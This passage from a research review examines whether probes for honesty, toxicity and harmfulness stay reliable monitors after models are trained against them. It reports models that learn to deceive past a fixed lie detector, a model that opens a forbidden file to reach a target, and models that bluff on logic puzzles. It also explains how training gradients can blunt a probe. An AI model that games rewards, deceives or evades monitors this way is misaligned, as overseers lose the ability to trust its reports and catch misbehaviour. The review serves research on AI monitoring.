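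Ren and colleagues did not measure whether honesty became easier to read, as they report no probe results from before or after the training. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) found in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* that similar fine-tuning made two newer models more honest on MASK, although less so than adding honesty directions to the activations while the models ran. Like Ren and colleagues, they report only honesty scores.

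These honesty scores do not measure legibility. Suppose honest answers have a reading of 1 along an honesty direction and lies have a reading of −1, with the cutoff at 0. If training adds 2 to every reading, honest answers move to 3 and lies to 1. The AUC is still 1.0, but the old cutoff now classifies every lie as honest. If training instead moves every reading to 3, the AUC falls to 0.5. If the model lies as often as before in both cases, its honesty score doesn't change in either.

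LoRRA's labels, like those of some lie detectors, record which prompt the model received, not whether it was honest.

### Measuring honesty and legibility together

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) includes the measurement missing from the LoRRA experiments. The researchers fitted probes to examples of instructed deception, then used the probes' scores to train Qwen3-14B. For each token of an answer, the loss was

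max(0, 1 + z)

where a positive score z indicates dishonesty. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, one with −0.4 adds 0.6, and one with −1 or less adds nothing. A second term discouraged changes in the model's answers to ordinary requests.

Probes that stayed fixed during training were a poor signal because their scores could improve while the unwanted behaviour continued. With probes updated after each training step, the model became more honest on MASK and kept its general abilities. A new probe fitted to the trained model had an AUC comparable to one fitted to the original model.

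Honesty remained decodable, but the training did not make it noticeably more so. The new probe was refitted after training, so its success does not show that a probe fitted before training would have stayed accurate. Because the examples came from instructed deception, the result is also weak evidence about lies that a model tells without being asked.

Fine-tuning with adapters does not reliably help probes detect hallucinations either. These are plausible but false statements that a model may not recognise as false. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), detectors that used only the models' outputs improved in almost all settings after such fine-tuning, while linear probes improved in some and got worse in others.

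### Rewarding answers that a fixed detector accepts

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a lie detector influences the reward. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, the system prompt states that an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

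The detector was a linear probe on a middle layer of the original model. Cundy and Gleave fitted it to 5 percent of the examples, using the correct labels, then kept it fixed. They used it to help simulated human labellers choose between the two answers to each remaining question. The labellers tended to prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flagged the lie. This represents people liking a false answer because they cannot tell that it is false.

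The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on these choices, mainly with reinforcement learning. The training objective was

reward − β·KL

where KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away.

Models were more honest after training when the detector caught most lies and when they stayed close to the reference model. After training with a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, 8 percent of the model's answers were deceptive. Some of that 8 percent may be judging errors, because GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time. Raising β, which keeps the model closer to the reference model, brought the rate of deception towards zero when the detector caught only about 70 percent of lies, but mattered much less when it caught about 90 percent.

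A different training method, which used fixed pairs of answers instead of having the model generate new ones, kept the deception rate below 25 percent at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Under other conditions, training produced models that often deceived without the detector catching it.

The benefit of keeping a model close to its starting point depends on that starting point being honest. Llama-3.1-8B had already received training that encouraged honesty, so penalizing change helped preserve that honesty. The same penalty would tend to preserve deception in a model that already deceived.

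The experiment also doesn't show whether the trained models' own activations still distinguished honesty from deception. To test the detector on a trained model's answers, Cundy and Gleave passed the text through the original model and applied the detector to the original model's activations. The results therefore show only whether a fixed detector, using a fixed model's activations, classified the answers correctly.

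### Keeping the gradient out of the probe

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied probes to the trained models' own activations. They compared ways of using a probe's score in training and found that the probe's later reliability depended largely on whether the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, passed through the probe.

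When a model is penalised for a probe's score, the gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

average of q·∇log π + average of ∇q

Here q is the score of an answer and π is the probability that the model gives it. The first part makes high-scoring answers less likely. The second changes the activations so that the same answer gets a lower score. Suppose a model lies half the time, with a score of 0.9 for lies and 0.1 for honest answers, so the average score is 0.5. Reducing lies to one answer in ten lowers the average to 0.18. Changing the activations instead, so that lies also score 0.1, lowers the average to 0.1, but the model still lies half the time. Researchers can remove the second part by treating the score as a fixed number when they calculate the gradient.

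In one test, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target. A file contained the target, but the instructions prohibited opening it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15 percent of attempts to 100 percent within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file, and by the end of training it solved 96 to 98 percent of the problems honestly.

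These improvements occurred with and without a gradient through the probe, but the probe's later accuracy differed between the two cases. The researchers ran a similar test with harmful answers from two other models. The figures for harmful answers are AUCs, and those for the forbidden file are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on positive and negative examples. Chance is 0.5 for both.

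| Concept | Original probe before training | Same probe, gradient through it | Same probe, no gradient through it | Refitted after training with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

Fel and colleagues describe the original probe as largely reliable when no gradient passes through it. That is fair for harmful answers, but for the forbidden file the probe's error rate rose from 2 percent to between 10 and 13 percent. That increase could matter a great deal in a monitor that checks millions of actions.

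The researchers also tested the probes by running the trained models on texts that existed before the training. These tests show whether a probe still works on familiar examples, but not whether it would detect new kinds of misbehaviour in the trained model's own answers. This helps reconcile the results with those of Cundy and Gleave, who also passed no gradient through their detector, but tested it on new answers and found it reliable only under some conditions. Blocking the gradient removes one cause of failure but doesn't ensure that the detector will work.

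A probe that still works after training also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. With longer training on the harmfulness reward, some answers became long moral lectures or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless.

Fel and colleagues also found that a concept's direction can move without making the original probe useless. In one model, the average difference between harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. Measuring the angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the old probe.

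In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) found a similar pattern in a small model, Gemma-3-1B. They trained it on pairs of its own answers, with either a text classifier or a set of probes choosing the less toxic answer in each pair. The probes only chose the training data, so no gradient passed through them. Before training, 23 percent of the model's answers were toxic. The table shows AUCs on the trained models for probes that were not used to choose answers.

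| Chooser | Toxic answers after training | Probes fitted before training | Probes fitted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity was easier to read after training with probes than after training with the text classifier. This may be because training with the classifier removed the obvious cases and left borderline answers that were harder to detect. Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy.

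In another experiment, they added the probe's score to the loss and let the gradient pass through. The probes used in training had AUCs between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. This drop was much smaller than in Fel and colleagues' tests, so the harm from letting the gradient through can vary widely.

None of these experiments used honesty as the concept, and a probe for honesty may be less reliable because honesty is harder to label correctly.

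### A truth probe on models that learned to bluff

Reinforcement learning can make a model dishonest even when the reward does not involve a lie detector. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles that asked whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. For example, given the facts p₁ and p₂ and the rules "p₁ and p₂ imply p₃" and "p₃ implies p₄", the goal p₄ follows. If the last rule requires p₆ instead of p₃, the goal does not follow, because nothing establishes p₆.

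The reward paid an amount b whenever the model said that the goal followed but gave no valid proof, even if the claim was false. It paid r for saying that the goal did not follow, but only if the model correctly listed everything that did. If the model succeeds at this with probability p, an honest attempt earns more than a bluff on average when

p·r > b

With p = 0.77 and b = 0.6, the average reward for an honest attempt is 0.77 if r is 1, which is more than b, but 0.54 if r is 0.7, which is less. Bottman and Oblomkov found that this comparison predicted fairly well whether a model would stay honest. Some models just below the threshold recovered because training improved their success rate before they stopped attempting honest answers.

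Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the model's activations at the end of the puzzle, before it answered, to predict whether the goal followed. The probe was 99 percent accurate. They then froze it and applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff on at least 80 percent of the puzzles whose goals did not follow. Its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. On harder puzzles, where the probe was 90 percent accurate before reinforcement learning, its AUC on six bluffing models was between 0.895 and 0.953.

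The probe still ranked the puzzles well, but its original cutoff no longer worked. The next table gives the range of average scores across models trained on the easier puzzles. A score above 0 means the probe classifies the goal as "following".

| Puzzle and model | Average probe score |
|---|---|
| Goal follows, bluffing models | 22 to 27 |
| Goal does not follow, bluffing models | 2 to 13 |
| Goal does not follow, honest models | −18 to −9 |

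With the original cutoff, the probe misclassified 55 to 98 percent of the puzzles whose goals did not follow, so a monitor would often have missed the bluff. A higher cutoff could separate the two kinds of puzzle, but setting it requires measuring how far the scores have moved, such as by testing the probe on new examples with known answers.

The difference between AUC and accuracy also matters when comparing studies of frozen probes. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured their frozen probe's decline by accuracy, which depends on the cutoff, so that result alone cannot show whether the probe had stopped ranking examples correctly.

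Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the bluffing models still represented the truth, which is reasonable because these models gave the same answer to nearly every puzzle while their activations still differed according to the correct one. But the probe may also have tracked the answer the model was about to give. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered almost every easier puzzle correctly, so that answer was nearly always the right one. Jayabahu's ally trials had the same ambiguity. If the probe partly tracked the coming answer, its scores would move towards "follows" when the model began to bluff, as they did.

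This probe estimates whether a goal follows from the rules, so even a perfect version would not directly detect dishonesty. To find a bluff, a monitor would have to compare the probe's estimate with the model's answer.

### Probes for deception in general

Bottman and Oblomkov contrast their result with work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) on models trained to write code. These models sometimes earned reward by cheating instead of solving the problem. After training, a probe fitted for this kind of task still separated cheating from honest code, while general deception probes did much worse.

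The two sets of results are compatible because the probes had different jobs:

| | Logic-puzzle probe | General deception probes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whether a goal follows from the rules | Deception of many kinds |
| Domain tested | The same kind of puzzle as in fitting | Code written for a reward |
| Model used for fitting | The model before reinforcement learning | The model after reinforcement learning |

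The last row helps explain why the general probes failed. Researchers had refitted them to the trained model, so the probes did not depend on directions staying fixed during training. The broader concept and the change of domain are more likely causes, but the comparison cannot separate them because both changed together. The coding probe's success also does not show that it detected deception, since cheating code may have recognisable features of its own.

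The results fit von Klinski and colleagues' finding that earlier lie detectors each failed in at least one new situation. Narrow probes seem more dependable, but their labels come from tasks where someone can determine the correct answer. In the logic puzzles, a program could check every answer, and the researchers left some claims unchecked to see whether the model would bluff. An honesty probe would be most useful for claims nobody can check, but developers would have no direct way to correct its cutoff for those claims.
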